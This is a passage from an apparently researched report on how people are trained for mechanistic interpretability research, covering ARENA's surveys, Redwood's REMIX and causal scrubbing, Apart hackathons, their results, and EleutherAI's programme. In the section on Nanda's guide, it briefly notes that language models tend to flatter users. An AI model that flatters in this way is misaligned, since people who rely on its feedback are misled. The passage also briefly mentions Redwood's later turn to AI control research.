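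Confidence in interpretability rose by between 2.4 and 3.3 points in every cohort. Participants end up much more confident about identifying circuits than about interpretability as a whole, rating themselves 8.0 and 6.1 after ARENA 5.0. This makes sense for a course built on exercises, since reproducing one circuit in a notebook also gives participants a better idea of how much of the field they have left to learn.

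ARENA's figures on jobs need more careful reading. Eight participants finished ARENA 5.0 with a confirmed full-time position in AI safety, but most had the offer before they arrived, as did all six who had confirmed positions at the end of 8.0. Four had one at the end of 6.0, and the report on 7.0 mentions none. ARENA's narrower claims about what the courses led to are more informative. It credits the 6.0 course with one part-time role and at least two hiring processes, the 7.0 course with one hiring process and the 8.0 course with two. By the last day, then, the course had visibly changed the prospects of at least six people out of 82. The count is low partly because it is taken so early, which leaves out participants who spend the next three months applying for jobs.

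### What the ratings can show

The same participants answered the same questions five weeks apart, and their ratings showed large, consistent increases. This is good evidence that participants become more confident, which matters because people who doubt their ability to do research may never apply to do any. The ratings are much weaker evidence of how much participants learned, and weaker still as evidence of how much of that learning was due to ARENA.

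Participants' understanding of the scale can change during the course. Someone who has never looked inside a model may rate themselves 4 at first, then realise how little they knew and that 2 would have been fairer. Some participants in 6.0 told ARENA that this had happened, and if so, the averages understate their progress. ARENA then began asking people at the end how accurate their first ratings had been, and the answers varied too much for a single correction to work. In 7.0 roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In 8.0 most thought they had been about right, a sizeable minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and two thought they had overestimated themselves.

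Participants in ARENA 8.0, its most academically senior cohort, initially rated themselves lower than the previous cohort had in reinforcement learning (3.0 against 4.0) and evaluations (3.7 against 4.5). ARENA suggested that doctoral researchers from other fields were more aware of what they didn't know, rather than concluding that the cohort was weaker. That may well be right, but if self-ratings can be low for reasons other than low skill, high ratings at the end of the course may not show high skill either.

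The survey also has no comparison group, so it can't separate what the course added from what participants would have learned without it. ARENA's participants are capable and motivated, and many would have spent those five weeks learning something relevant anyway. Their guesses about self-study are meant to fill this gap, but they come from people who have just enjoyed a course and have not tried the alternative. The guesses also assume that the person would have finished. One ARENA 8.0 participant thought the main benefit was not speed, but that the course "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". If many people would have given up on self-study, a guess of 9.6 weeks greatly understates the value of the course.

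The results for evaluations also suggest caution. Confidence rose more in evaluations than in interpretability in all four cohorts, yet participants thought they needed the course less for evaluations, consistently guessing that they could have learned that material alone in less than two weeks.

ARENA could collect better evidence without much difficulty by setting a short unseen interpretability task at the start and end of the course, and giving the same task to applicants who narrowly missed a place. James Hindmarch, who leads the programme, has said that ARENA looked at what happened to applicants near the borderline and found that attending had an effect. But the analysis is unpublished, and he conceded that having ARENA on a CV might explain the effect as well as anything participants learned there.

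### The course outside London

ARENA's participants also rate the course's venue, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), and the average was 9.4 or higher in each of the four cohorts. They mention lunches with researchers, evening talks and the absence of distractions. It is unclear how much of the course's effect comes from the exercises and how much from spending five weeks there with most practical matters taken care of.

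TARA, an Australian version of the course, is a useful test because participants take it part-time. Its organisers reported that 90% of the first cohort finished. There were 19 graduates, so about 21 people started. Graduates gave it an average recommendation score of 9.43 out of 10. Fifteen of the 19 said they were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety, and several had already found roles or published research. The course cost 899 Australian dollars per participant, excluding at least some of the organisers' pay, which came from other grants.

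The part-time course's completion rate is close to that of ARENA 8.0, where 26 of the 27 people who started finished, even though part-time participants have many more opportunities to drop out. So people can finish the material without a full-time stay in London, at least if they have applied for a place and study alongside others. The results don't show whether they learned as much, because recommendation scores and motivation don't measure skill. One cohort of about 20 people is also a small sample.

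ARBOx, in Oxford, compresses the ARENA course into two weeks. The second ARBOx kept the days on transformers, induction heads and the indirect object circuit, and added one more interpretability notebook. It spent two days on reinforcement learning and three on a project. Of the 19 participants who answered a survey, 14 were happy with the length and the other five wanted a longer course. Their agreement that ARBOx had helped them develop technical skills averaged 9.15 out of 10. These are again the participants' own judgements, but they suggest that a course less than half as long can keep much of what people value in ARENA.

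### Nanda's two guides

A reader who can't attend a course can follow a written guide, and Nanda has published two. The first, "Concrete Steps", came out in December 2022, around the time he began publishing his list of problems. It set out what a newcomer needed for a "decent baseline" in the subject. It was already practical, and Nanda saw no sharp boundary between reading and doing research. He thought a reader who wanted to engage deeply with a paper should experiment with the model described in it and test its basic claims.

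The second guide, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), is stricter about time. It divides the work into three stages:

1. Learn the basics for at most a month. Nanda means a full working month of about 200 hours, so a part-time learner can take longer.
2. Do a series of throwaway projects of one to five days each, for two to four weeks in all. The goal is to practise running and interpreting experiments, and the results need not be new or public.
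3. Move gradually to more ambitious projects in sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, review the work and drop the project unless it looks truly promising.

The first stage includes coding a simple transformer, and Nanda recommends ARENA's notebook for this. The reader should also be able to use activation patching, linear probes and existing sparse autoencoders on a model such as GPT-2 small, and to study a component by finding the texts that activate it most.

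One of his exercises shows what he means by learning through small experiments. The reader builds a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations:

1. Have a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
2. Run GPT-2 small on all of them and save the residual stream from a middle layer, leaving out the first token of each prompt because its activations are often abnormal.
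3. Average the happy activations, average the sad ones, and subtract: v = mean(happy) − mean(sad).
4. While the model continues some new prompts, replace each residual stream x with x + αv, where α sets the strength.
5. Have another language model rate how happy the results sound, and repeat with different values of α.

The last step matters because the effect depends heavily on α. If α is too small, nothing visible changes, and if it is too large, the text usually becomes incoherent. The ratings give the reader a number to check.

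Nanda cuts the reading because he often sees newcomers, especially from academic backgrounds, spend months on papers before they write any code. He wants them to read some papers during the first month while also coding. In his view, people discover what they don't know by doing a project, which also gives them a reason to learn it. He also sorts research skills by how quickly people get feedback on them. A beginner finds out within minutes whether a piece of code works, but may need months to find out whether a research question was a good one. He therefore thinks beginners should practise the quick skills first and rely on others for the slow ones, for example by extending an existing paper or taking an idea from a mentor.

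The biggest addition since 2022 is advice on using language models. Nanda thinks they struggle to beat experts but often beat novices, which makes them useful in a field the reader doesn't yet know. He recommends giving the model the relevant paper or source code with each question. A reader can also explain a technique in their own words, supply a review of the field, and ask the model to find mistakes in the explanation. Because models tend to flatter, Nanda suggests pretending that somebody else wrote the explanation and asking for help giving that person blunt feedback.

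He is even more emphatic about coding. He noticed that the fellows he supervised in MATS had become strikingly better within about six months, and he attributed a good part of this to better language models. This is an experienced supervisor's impression rather than a measurement, and other things may also have changed, including who applied. He expected this part of the guide to go out of date quickly, and newer models have since replaced the ones he named.

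The guide has no equivalent of ARENA's surveys, so we can't tell how many readers reach the third stage. It also lacks some of what a course provides. A language model can answer questions at any hour, much like a teaching assistant, but it won't follow up when a learner stops asking. Nanda still advises readers to prioritize finding a mentor.

### Teaching or research sprints

ARENA spends four weeks on exercises and one on project work. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that this is the wrong balance if the best way to learn research is a month of basics followed by a series of short projects, and cites Nanda's advice in support. Its author had taken part in or taught on many AI safety programmes, including ARENA and ARBOx, and was a research manager at MATS.

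The proposed course would have four one-week research sprints: one on interpretability, one on evaluations, one on training models to have particular flaws for researchers to study, and one on a topic of the participant's choice or on open-source software. An optional first week would teach engineering skills that the exercises leave out, such as estimating how much computing power a project needs and writing code with language models. MATS fellows could mentor for a week at a time. Applicants would learn ARENA's existing material beforehand and pass a test on it.

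The author mainly argues that the exercises train the wrong skills. An ARENA exercise is small, has one right answer and comes with tests to confirm it, whereas a researcher has to decide which experiment to run and whether to believe the result. The author also thinks that much of ARENA's value to the field comes from identifying promising people. At least four ARBOx participants went on to selective fellowships after only two weeks of teaching, and the author suspects they would have had a good chance of getting in without it.

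Hindmarch drew the opposite conclusion from those four people. He thought their success suggested that completing a structured curriculum makes someone a better applicant. Four cases can't settle this, because a programme that selects strong people would have successful graduates even if it taught them nothing. It would help to know what became of similar people whom ARBOx rejected.

His practical objection is stronger. He conceded much of the argument, since he expected four weeks of sprints to be more effective for people who already knew the material. But he doubted enough of them would apply, because learners generally struggle to get through the notebooks by themselves. He also pointed out that newcomers already have many research programmes to choose from, but relatively few that teach skills. Another commenter expected participants to arrive rusty and lose hours to software problems,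 and so thought the sprints would need teaching assistants too, and carefully prepared projects of 20 to 30 hours. An organiser of ARBOx agreed that sprints would be a good next step after a course like ARENA, but not a substitute for it.

A former ARENA participant who had since completed MATS agreed with the proposal. They thought a week was enough for the most valuable material, chiefly how transformers work and parts of the interpretability content. Solving the exercises had done little for their later research, and they thought coding agents could now handle many of the details in the notebooks. They had benefited most from the confidence to pursue research, the validation of getting in, and the people.

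ARENA's surveys offer a little support for this view. In ARENA 6.0, 14 participants named personal connections as their most valuable gain, 13 named confidence, and 11 named skills and knowledge. Skills came first in the other three cohorts, including 8.0, where 18 participants named them and 12 named connections. A course of sprints might also provide at least as much company and confidence as a course of exercises.

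The author later withdrew the argument that sprints would be easier to expand because they needed fewer teachers, and agreed with Hindmarch that the central comparison is hard to measure. ARENA could still attempt it by teaching one cohort the transformer and induction-head exercises together, then randomly assigning half of the pairs to a three-day research sprint and the other half to the usual notebooks. Researchers who didn't know which pairs had done the sprint could judge the projects in the capstone week. With fewer than 30 people in a cohort, ARENA would need several courses to detect anything but a large difference.

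## Redwood Research's month-long programme, REMIX

In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood Research ran a programme with almost the reverse of ARENA's timetable. Participants in the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, or REMIX, were to spend one week on exercises and at least three on research. Redwood had recently published its work with UC Berkeley on the indirect object circuit. It wanted many more explanations of the same kind and was willing to get them from people who had never done interpretability before.

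### The plan

Redwood Research announced that it expected to host 30 to 50 people in Berkeley, California, for a month or longer, mostly in December and January. It offered to pay for their housing, travel and time, though it had not settled the rates when applications opened. Applicants filled in a form, took online programming tests and had an interview. They needed to know Python, linear algebra and a numerical library such as PyTorch. Redwood was especially interested in people who had done experiments in any field, including economics and biology, and called the core skill "rigorous curiosity". Anyone who didn't understand the transformer had to build one first, using preparatory materials.

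The training week used pair programming, as in Redwood's earlier bootcamp, MLAB, and followed Redwood's own recent research:

- Monday: use Redwood's software to read and change a model's activations.
- Tuesday: replicate results on induction heads in a small language model.
- Wednesday: test an explanation of those heads with causal scrubbing, Redwood's new method.
- Thursday: do the same for a small model that judges whether brackets are balanced.
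- Friday: replicate part of the indirect object work.

Participants would then split into small groups, each trying to explain how a model, probably GPT-2 small, produces some behaviour. The groups would present their findings and criticise one another's. By default, Redwood's staff would direct the research, so participants didn't need their own research question. Redwood also looked for a few participants to come early, stay for about two months and advise the others.

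The software was Redwood's own. It represents a model as a graph of calculations and lets the user rewrite the graph, for example by giving one component a different input while everything else stays the same. Redwood thought its experiments would be "quite error-prone and painful" with other tools.

### The bet on working in parallel

Redwood's researchers had explained only a few model behaviours, and they didn't know how far the findings applied to other tasks or models. They thought explaining more behaviours would help them find out, and that each new one might reveal something surprising. The experiments were also easy to control, because a researcher can rerun a model with exactly one thing changed.

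The main obstacle was checking the results. A newcomer's account of a circuit can sound convincing and be wrong, and Redwood had expected research by a large group to be unreliable without a clear standard of evidence. It changed its mind because of causal scrubbing, a method that automatically generates tests from an explanation and so would make dozens of explanations much quicker to review. Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious results that participants submitted for internal review, but they could explore with any technique.

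Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, thought the research would probably justify the money spent on the programme, and perhaps the organisers' time as well. But he saw strong reasons to doubt this, and admitted that the decision to run the programme also depended on training people, some of whom might join Redwood, and on gaining experience with large projects. He also warned that Redwood had chosen its earlier examples because they looked easy to explain.

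### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, set out to measure how well an explanation accounts for a model's behaviour, a question that they thought earlier work had neglected. Their method relies on the fact that any explanation of a circuit implies that some of the model's activity doesn't matter. If so, replacing that activity should do no harm. In outline, the researcher does the following:

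1. State which components matter and what information about the input each of them carries.
2. Replace the activations of every other component with activations from inputs drawn at random.
3. Replace the activations of each component that matters too, but only with activations from inputs that agree on the information it supposedly carries.
4. Measure how well the model still performs, averaged over many inputs.

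The third step makes the method stricter than switching off everything outside a circuit. Suppose the hypothesis about the bracket-judging model is that one attention head carries information only about whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, while other components check their order. The researcher may then replace the head's output on the balanced input "(())" with its output on "))((", which is unbalanced but also has two brackets of each kind. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still judge "(())" to be balanced. If it starts making mistakes, the head was probably also carrying other information, such as the order of the brackets.

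Redwood usually reported the result as the percentage of loss recovered. Loss is a measure of prediction error, so lower is better:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the untouched model, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L_random is the loss when the model's answers are randomly paired with the wrong inputs. For example, if these losses were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the score would be 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%.

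Low scores count against an explanation, but no score can confirm one. For example, the hypothesis that every component matters and carries all the information about the input scores 100% because it permits no real replacements, yet it explains nothing. So a reviewer still has to judge whether an explanation is specific enough to be interesting, which Redwood had no algorithm to do.

### How GPT-2 small handles "greater than"

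The best-documented result of the programme is *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). According to a footnote, Michael Hanna and Ollie Liu did the work as part of REMIX. Alexandre Variengien, a lead author of the indirect object paper, supervised them during an internship at Redwood.

The task is to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 reads 1732 as two tokens, "17" and "32", so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. The team generated 10,000 such sentences from 120 nouns and a range of start years. They left out years such as 1700, which GPT-2 reads as a single token. For a start year ending in Y, they scored the model by

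probability difference = (total probability of years above Y) − (total probability of years up to and including Y)

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%, so at most about 9% of its probability went to wrong years. A model could do well on this measure by always answering "99", so the team also checked the probability of the year just after Y minus that of the year just before Y. This difference averaged 6.0%, which suggests that the model was using the start year.

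They looked for the components responsible using path patching, a form of activation patching that Wang and colleagues had introduced. It changes only what travels along a chosen route, such as from the MLP in layer 10 straight to the logits, whereas ordinary patching affects everything downstream of the changed component. They took the replacement activity from the same sentences with the start year's last two digits changed to 01. A component that normally favours years above 32 then favours years above 01, so the model makes more mistakes if that component matters.

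The team first patched the direct path from each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs to the logits, one at a time. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 (counting from zero) mattered most, along with one head in layer 9. These four MLPs get the start year from attention heads, so the team worked backwards from them and found six more heads, in layers 5 to 8. The full circuit has seven heads and four MLPs.

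The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs do the comparison. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years above Y, while the MLP in layer 11 mostly raises those of roughly the first 50 years above Y. The MLP in layer 8 works mainly through later MLPs. Patching its direct route to the logits cut performance by 14%, while patching its routes through later MLPs cut it by 39%. For the MLP in layer 10, the corresponding drops were 56% and 16%.

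The comparison is also spread across neurons within each MLP. The layer 10 MLP has 3,072 neurons, and most have almost no effect on the task. No single neuron can do the comparison, because its activation only strengthens or weakens a fixed pattern of output years, while the right pattern depends on Y. When the team added up the contributions of the ten most important neurons, they got a rough version of "greater than".

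In the main test, the team gave the original sentences only to the circuit and the 01 sentences to the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they swapped the inputs, it fell to −36.6%, meaning the model put more probability on wrong years than on correct ones. This is strong evidence that the circuit accounts for most of the model's performance on the task and that the model needs it. The test is simpler than causal scrubbing, though, because it checks which connections matter without checking what information each component carries. Like other patching experiments, it also misses whatever the two sets of sentences have in common, which here is the need for a year.

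How the MLPs make the comparison is less clear. The team found that the model's internal representations of the start years were arranged in order, which seemed a plausible basis for comparing them, but deleting the dimensions that showed this order changed performance little. When the team removed information about the year from the heads' output more thoroughly, the probability difference fell only to 64.7%.

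The circuit also worked on some other prompts. With the rest of the model patched as before, it recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences about when something started and ended, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a rising list of years, it recovered only 67.8% until the team added one more MLP and two more heads.

More surprisingly, the circuit explained some of GPT-2's mistakes. When a span starts in a year BC, the numbers should go down, but the model still predicts a larger one. Hanna and colleagues traced this error to the same circuit. Yet GPT-2 doesn't use the circuit to complete "17YY is smaller than 17" (where YY is the last two digits), although it would have helped. Instead, the model just repeats YY. The team concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorising answers and understanding numbers.

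This is an impressive result for a project that began in a month-long programme, but it took longer than a month and had more help than most beginners get. Redwood kept providing computing power and travel money after REMIX ended, and Hanna ran the final experiments and drafted the paper. He was experienced for a newcomer, having already co-written a paper on what probes can reveal about a model. The greater-than paper came out in spring 2023 and appeared at NeurIPS that year.

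### What else came of it

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Arthur Conmy and others, presents ACDC, an algorithm that automates part of the search for a circuit. In the acknowledgements, Conmy and his co-authors describe Redwood's support through REMIX as essential and thank Oliver Hayman for work on an earlier prototype during the programme. ACDC fits one of Redwood's original aims, to collect enough examples to help automate the research. But Conmy had already worked on the indirect object paper, so ACDC is poor evidence of what a beginner could do in a month.

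Redwood planned for 30 to 50 participants, but it doesn't seem to have published how many took part, how many projects they started or how many of those led to anything public. If Redwood filled 30 places and everyone worked in pairs, there would have been about 15 projects. At least two papers came out of the programme, but these numbers don't give a success rate, because other projects may have led to private write-ups, or to posts or papers that are harder to trace. No survey of participants seems to be public either. Hanna and colleagues say that REMIX provided "many of the ideas, techniques, and collaborations" behind their paper, which suggests that they gained more from it than time and money.

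### Why Redwood lost interest

Redwood's leaders were losing confidence in the research at about the time participants arrived. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked with Shlegeris on interpretability, recalls that they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX. Shlegeris recalls a week's break in a mechanistic interpretability bootcamp, presumably REMIX, in about December 2022. He walked around the empty classroom where he had been giving talks, wondered whether the subject deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and grew more sceptical.

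Causal scrubbing was part of the reason. When Redwood applied it to explanations that researchers had proposed over the years, the scores were "pretty unimpressive", including for behaviours that Shlegeris had thought they understood. Exposing weak explanations was one of the method's purposes, but the results also undermined the case for producing many more explanations.

Greenblatt had meanwhile tried to work out how small models choose between "is" and "was". He found a large collection of small rules and corrections that he could not reduce to a simple procedure. The two also considered possible uses of interpretability and often found easier methods that didn't need a detailed explanation of the model.

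During 2023 Redwood turned to problems where access to a model's internals might give a clear advantage, and then to AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Redwood still describes REMIX as a programme that "ran for the first time" that winter, but no second round seems to have followed. Shlegeris and Greenblatt don't say why. The most likely explanation is the change of direction, since Redwood would have had little reason to train another group for research it was leaving.

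With hindsight, Shlegeris thinks Redwood basically should not have worked on interpretability. If it did, he thinks it should have made many quick, simple observations, like biologists with the first microscope, and reported whatever looked interesting. REMIX could have supplied the people for this, but Redwood had planned to hold participants' serious results to a much more demanding standard. Greenblatt says Nanda picks out projects that look promising and gives them to his MATS fellows. Greenblatt considers this approach productive, though he doubts that mechanistic interpretability will solve most safety problems.

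## Weekend hackathons and open online projects

REMIX participants worked for at least a month under the direction of Redwood's staff. In a research hackathon, which is open to almost anyone, teams form on a Friday, choose a question and hand in a short report on Sunday. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation that works mainly online, held its first hackathon on interpretability with Nanda from 11 to 13 November 2022, a few weeks before he began publishing his list of problems.

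### The November weekend

Participants worked in teams of up to six, either online or at sites in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta. Apart also invited people who couldn't code. Nanda gave a 90-minute introductory talk on Friday evening, using the library that became TransformerLens, and the organisers supplied starter code. Teams had 42.5 hours, including time for sleep, from 7:30 p.m. Central European Time on Friday to 2 p.m. on Sunday. Participants in Apart's previous hackathon had worked for 17 hours on average.

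*Results from the interpretability hackathon*, by Nanda and Apart's Esben Kran, reports 147 sign-ups and 25 entries from about 70 people, so roughly half of those who signed up finished a project. Participants rated the entries on five criteria, and Apart Research's public entry page, *The Interpretability Hackathon*, shows 217 sets of ratings, nearly nine per entry. Kran and Nanda also judged the entries and made the final choice of four winners. The prizes totaled $2,200.

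The entries had little in common. One team studied how a small transformer finds the smallest number in a list. Another asked why Whisper, a speech recognition model, repeats itself when a recording ends in silence, and a third altered what an Atari-playing agent saw in order to change its behaviour. A few others looked for a known mechanism, such as induction heads or the indirect object circuit, in a different model, a sensible project for a beginner with two days.

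Twenty-eight people answered a survey afterwards. Their average estimate of their chance of working on interpretability rose from 52.5% to 60%. This is a small change in expectations, reported by a minority of participants who probably enjoyed the weekend more than most.

### What the winners found

Lucas Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil investigated a puzzle from the indirect object paper. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy a name into the output, other heads took over. The three tried several ways of disabling heads and saw similar behaviour each time. They also found that the backup heads have backups of their own. Nanda was delighted by these "backup backup heads", but he most wanted to know why they react as they do, which the project did not answer.

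Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Oscar Persson and Jochem Hölscher tested ROME, a method for changing a single fact stored in a language model, by editing a model to place the Louvre in Rome. Afterwards, mentioning the Louvre tended to make the model bring up Rome, even in an unrelated sentence about where Barack Obama is from. The ROME paper's test for such side effects missed this one. The team proposed a harder test, but by Sunday they could only predict that it would catch the problem. A project like this suits a weekend because one clear counterexample is enough to show that a test is weak.

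Another team trained a network to play Connect Four, a game people already know how to play perfectly, and looked for human concepts in its activations. They reported finding some and said this helped them beat the network. Nanda thought the idea was promising but that the team hadn't made much progress, so a prize in this hackathon didn't always mean a solid result.

### From Foote's weekend project to Neuron to Graph

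The fourth winner, Alex Foote, worked alone. The texts that activate a neuron most can be long, and most of their words are irrelevant, so Foote wrote a program that removed words until it had the shortest string that still activated the neuron in a similar way. The program then replaced each remaining word with likely alternatives from BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, and measured the activation again. One neuron's activation was 2.90 on a scrap of markup that refers to a figure, but fell to 0.04 without the first two characters.

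Nanda loved the idea but pointed out a basic mistake. The model processes text from left to right, so changing the text after the neuron's peak activation tests nothing. In Foote's example, the four variants that kept the activation at 2.90 all had altered endings, so we may learn little about the neuron from them.

By April 2023 the project had become a workshop paper with four co-authors, one of them Nanda. The method in Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), *N2G*, short for Neuron to Graph, takes account of his correction:

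1. Find the token on which the neuron is most active and discard everything after it. Add back the earlier tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half its original value.
2. Hide each remaining token in turn and calculate its importance, 1 − (activation with the token hidden / activation without hiding it).
3. Replace the important tokens with BERT's suggestions to find other contexts that activate the neuron.
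4. Combine the results into a graph of the tokens that activate the neuron and the earlier tokens they depend on.

For example, if hiding a token lowers the activation from 2.0 to 0.4, its importance is 0.8. That is above the paper's threshold of 0.75, so the token goes into the graph.

The graph can also predict where the neuron will fire in new text, so researchers can score it. For 50 random neurons in the first layer of a six-layer model, the graphs predicted 85% of the real firings on average, and 74% of the firings they predicted were real. In the last layer, these figures fell to 67% and 45%. Neurons in later layers tend to respond to broader ideas, which a list of exact tokens captures poorly.

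In May, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) published a longer version, *Neuron to Graph*. They built a graph for each of the model's 18,432 neurons, which took about 48 hours on one graphics card, or nine seconds per neuron. They also compared the graphs with a simple table of the tokens that had activated each neuron, ignoring context. On F1, which combines the two percentages above into a score between 0 and 1, the graphs beat the table by 0.68 to 0.53 in the first layer and by 0.37 to 0.27 in the last. Even so, the graphs describe neurons in later layers poorly.

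Even these scores are probably too high. The test texts came from the 20 that activate each neuron most, which leaves out weaker activations, and the model is of a type designed to have neurons that are easier to interpret. On Sunday evening Foote had only the central idea, working code and two case studies. The graphs, the scoring and the comparison with a simpler method came over the next six months, with help from more experienced researchers.

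### The " an" neuron

The best-known project from these hackathons, *We Discovered An Neuron*, came from the next interpretability weekend, in January 2023, which drew 15 entries. Joseph Miller, an engineer working on AI alignment, and Clement Neo, a third-year undergraduate, took part from London and submitted it 93 seconds before the deadline.

They wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the following word, which the model hasn't yet produced because it generates one token at a time. It was surprisingly hard to find a prompt for which " an" (the space is part of the token) was the model's first choice, so they moved from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 Large. The prompt they settled on starts with a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, then breaks off after "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave " an" a probability of 64%.

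Changing "apple" to "lemon" made the model prefer " a", which gave them a clean and a corrupted prompt for activation patching. They then narrowed the search in stages:

1. They converted the residual stream into logits after every layer, as if the model ended there, and compared the logits of " an" and " a". The difference jumped after the MLP in layer 31 (counting from zero).
2. They patched whole layers from the clean run into the corrupted one. The MLPs in layers 0 and 31 stood out. The first MLP matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, so they concentrated on layer 31.
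3. They patched the neurons of that MLP one at a time. This is possible because neurons in the same MLP don't affect one another. Neuron 892 alone restored 50% of the logit difference.

Patching the entire MLP restored 49%, slightly less than patching the single neuron did. The thousands of other neurons in the layer therefore made almost no net contribution on this prompt, though some may have had opposing effects that cancelled out.

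Miller and Neo already claimed in the abstract of their weekend entry that this one neuron is largely responsible for predicting " an". The entry won, but it came only eleventh for both generality and relevance to safety. Nanda had not seen anyone seriously apply activation patching to single neurons before, and was surprised that it worked. He found the patching results convincing and the other evidence weaker. In one test, for example, Miller and Neo reversed the sign of the neuron's activation instead of setting it to zero. Neurons in GPT-2 almost never have strongly negative activations, so the reversal could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the neuron's normal role. Nanda suggested measuring the neuron's activation on other text, checking which tokens its output weights favour, and turning the work into a blog post.

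Miller and Neo did all three within weeks. *Alignment Jam*, Kran's list of forum posts from Apart's hackathons, dates their longer account to 11 February 2023. They ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text, which gives much better evidence than one sentence about fruit trees. They found that the more active the neuron was, the more often the model's top prediction was " an", and at the highest activations it always was.

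They also explained how the neuron has this effect. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, its output weights, to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The model calculates the logit of a token by multiplying the final stream, number by number, with the token's own list and adding up the products. Leaving aside later layers and a final rescaling, the neuron therefore changes the logit of a token t by

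activation × (w · e_t)

where w is the neuron's output weights and e_t is the list for the token. Miller and Neo called w · e_t the "congruence" of the neuron with the token. For neuron 892 it was far higher with " an" than with ordinary words such as " any" and " had", and no other neuron in the model was as congruent with " an".

Miller and Neo then used congruence to look for similar neurons. Their first candidate, for " though", was disappointing because it also promoted " however". They got better results by requiring the neuron and token to be each other's most congruent match. In all five of the highest-scoring pairs, the neuron's activation was strongly linked to the prediction. They didn't know whether congruence would work as well for lower-ranked pairs.

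The neuron makes " an" more likely, but the original question was still open, because something earlier in the model has to work out that a word like "apple" is coming. The patching suggested that attention in layer 26 brings information about the apple to the end of the sentence, and Miller and Neo left that part for later. Several other neurons favour " an", so the model may have more than one way to produce it. GPT-2 Large ranked " an" first only about 1,500 times in text where it occurred 12,000 times. Miller and Neo took this as a sign that the model gives the word too low a probability. It may also mean that " a", which is much more common, usually ranks higher when the prediction is uncertain.

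A year later, Neo took up the missing half with Cohen and Barez. Their paper, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), calls such units "next-token neurons" and examines which attention heads activate them. They chose 200 of these neurons in GPT-2 Large, found the texts that activated each one most, and measured how closely each head's output matched the neuron's input weights. Some heads were quite specialised. One activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". The neuron for "number" had one head for rankings ("number one") and another for identification ("passport number").

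They then had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and tested the descriptions by asking GPT-4 to predict the head's activity on new texts. The average score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Some heads clearly have a role that can be described, but for most heads the descriptions were little help. Thirteen months after the hackathon, the paper extended the weekend's result to many more neurons and several more models, but it did not settle how GPT-2 chooses "an".

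Few weekend projects went that far. Around the end of 2024, Kran's list had 13 posts. Participants wrote about half of them, including two that presented solutions to interpretability challenges set by the researcher Stephen Casper. Authors or organisers have to add posts to the list, so it surely misses some.

### Apart's Studio and Fellowship

Foote and Neo both went on to work with Fazl Barez, an Apart-affiliated researcher who had helped with the November event. Apart later organised this kind of follow-up into two stages. It invites promising hackathon teams to its Studio, which began in late 2024, to develop a project proposal. It then chooses some of them for its Fellowship, which began in 2023, where they try to turn the proposal into a conference paper.

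| Stage | Length | People by November 2025 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon | 48 hours | over 5,000, at 45 events | $12,500 for 300 or more people |
| Studio | 4 to 6 weeks | 45 since December 2024 | $1,000 per person |
| Fellowship | 4 to 6 months | 105 | $5,000 per person |

Apart Research reported these figures itself in an appeal for donations, and they cover all its AI safety work, not only interpretability. It also counted 485 hackathon reports, 22 peer-reviewed papers and 30 placements at other organisations.

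The number of fellows is about 2% of the number of hackathon participants. The share of participants who became fellows could be different, because Apart doesn't say how many fellows came through a hackathon or whether it counts people once for each event they attended. The share who reached the Studio is harder to estimate, because Apart doesn't say how many people have participated in hackathons since the Studio opened. There was about one paper for every five fellows, but most papers have several authors, so more than a fifth of the fellows may have published. If each paper grew out of a different hackathon report, just under 5% of the reports led to a paper.

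In early 2026, Apart Research reported over 6,000 participants and 55 events, but still 22 papers. It had several papers under review the previous November, so it may not have updated that number.

Apart says the sequence has "a wide entry and a narrow exit" and considers it normal to stop after a weekend. This is because a hackathon costs about $40 per person, while a place in the Fellowship costs about 120 times as much. Apart selects people on finished work rather than credentials, much as Nanda chooses his MATS fellows through a two-week sprint.

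One of Apart's success stories is Philip Quirke, who studied the five-digit addition problem from Nanda's list. He came from a career in IT and had no AI experience, and Apart credits him with five papers and research positions at two organisations. Apart chose this example because it is impressive, so it shows what a participant can achieve rather than what usually happens.

### EleutherAI's summer programme

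EleutherAI, a research group that grew out of an online chat server, noticed that many newcomers to the server had no obvious way to start contributing. In July 2025 it invited applications to a *Summer of Open Science*, which ran through August and was soon renamed the Summer of Open AI Research, or SOAR (unrelated to the company OpenAI). It built the programme around projects that experienced researchers had already planned.

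According to EleutherAI's retrospective, the organisers had no budget and expected about 100 applications. They received more than 500 in two weeks and accepted 142 people for 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week. At the end, 99 of the 142 people accepted (70%) were still active. EleutherAI thought this was surprisingly good and expected a lower figure the next year.

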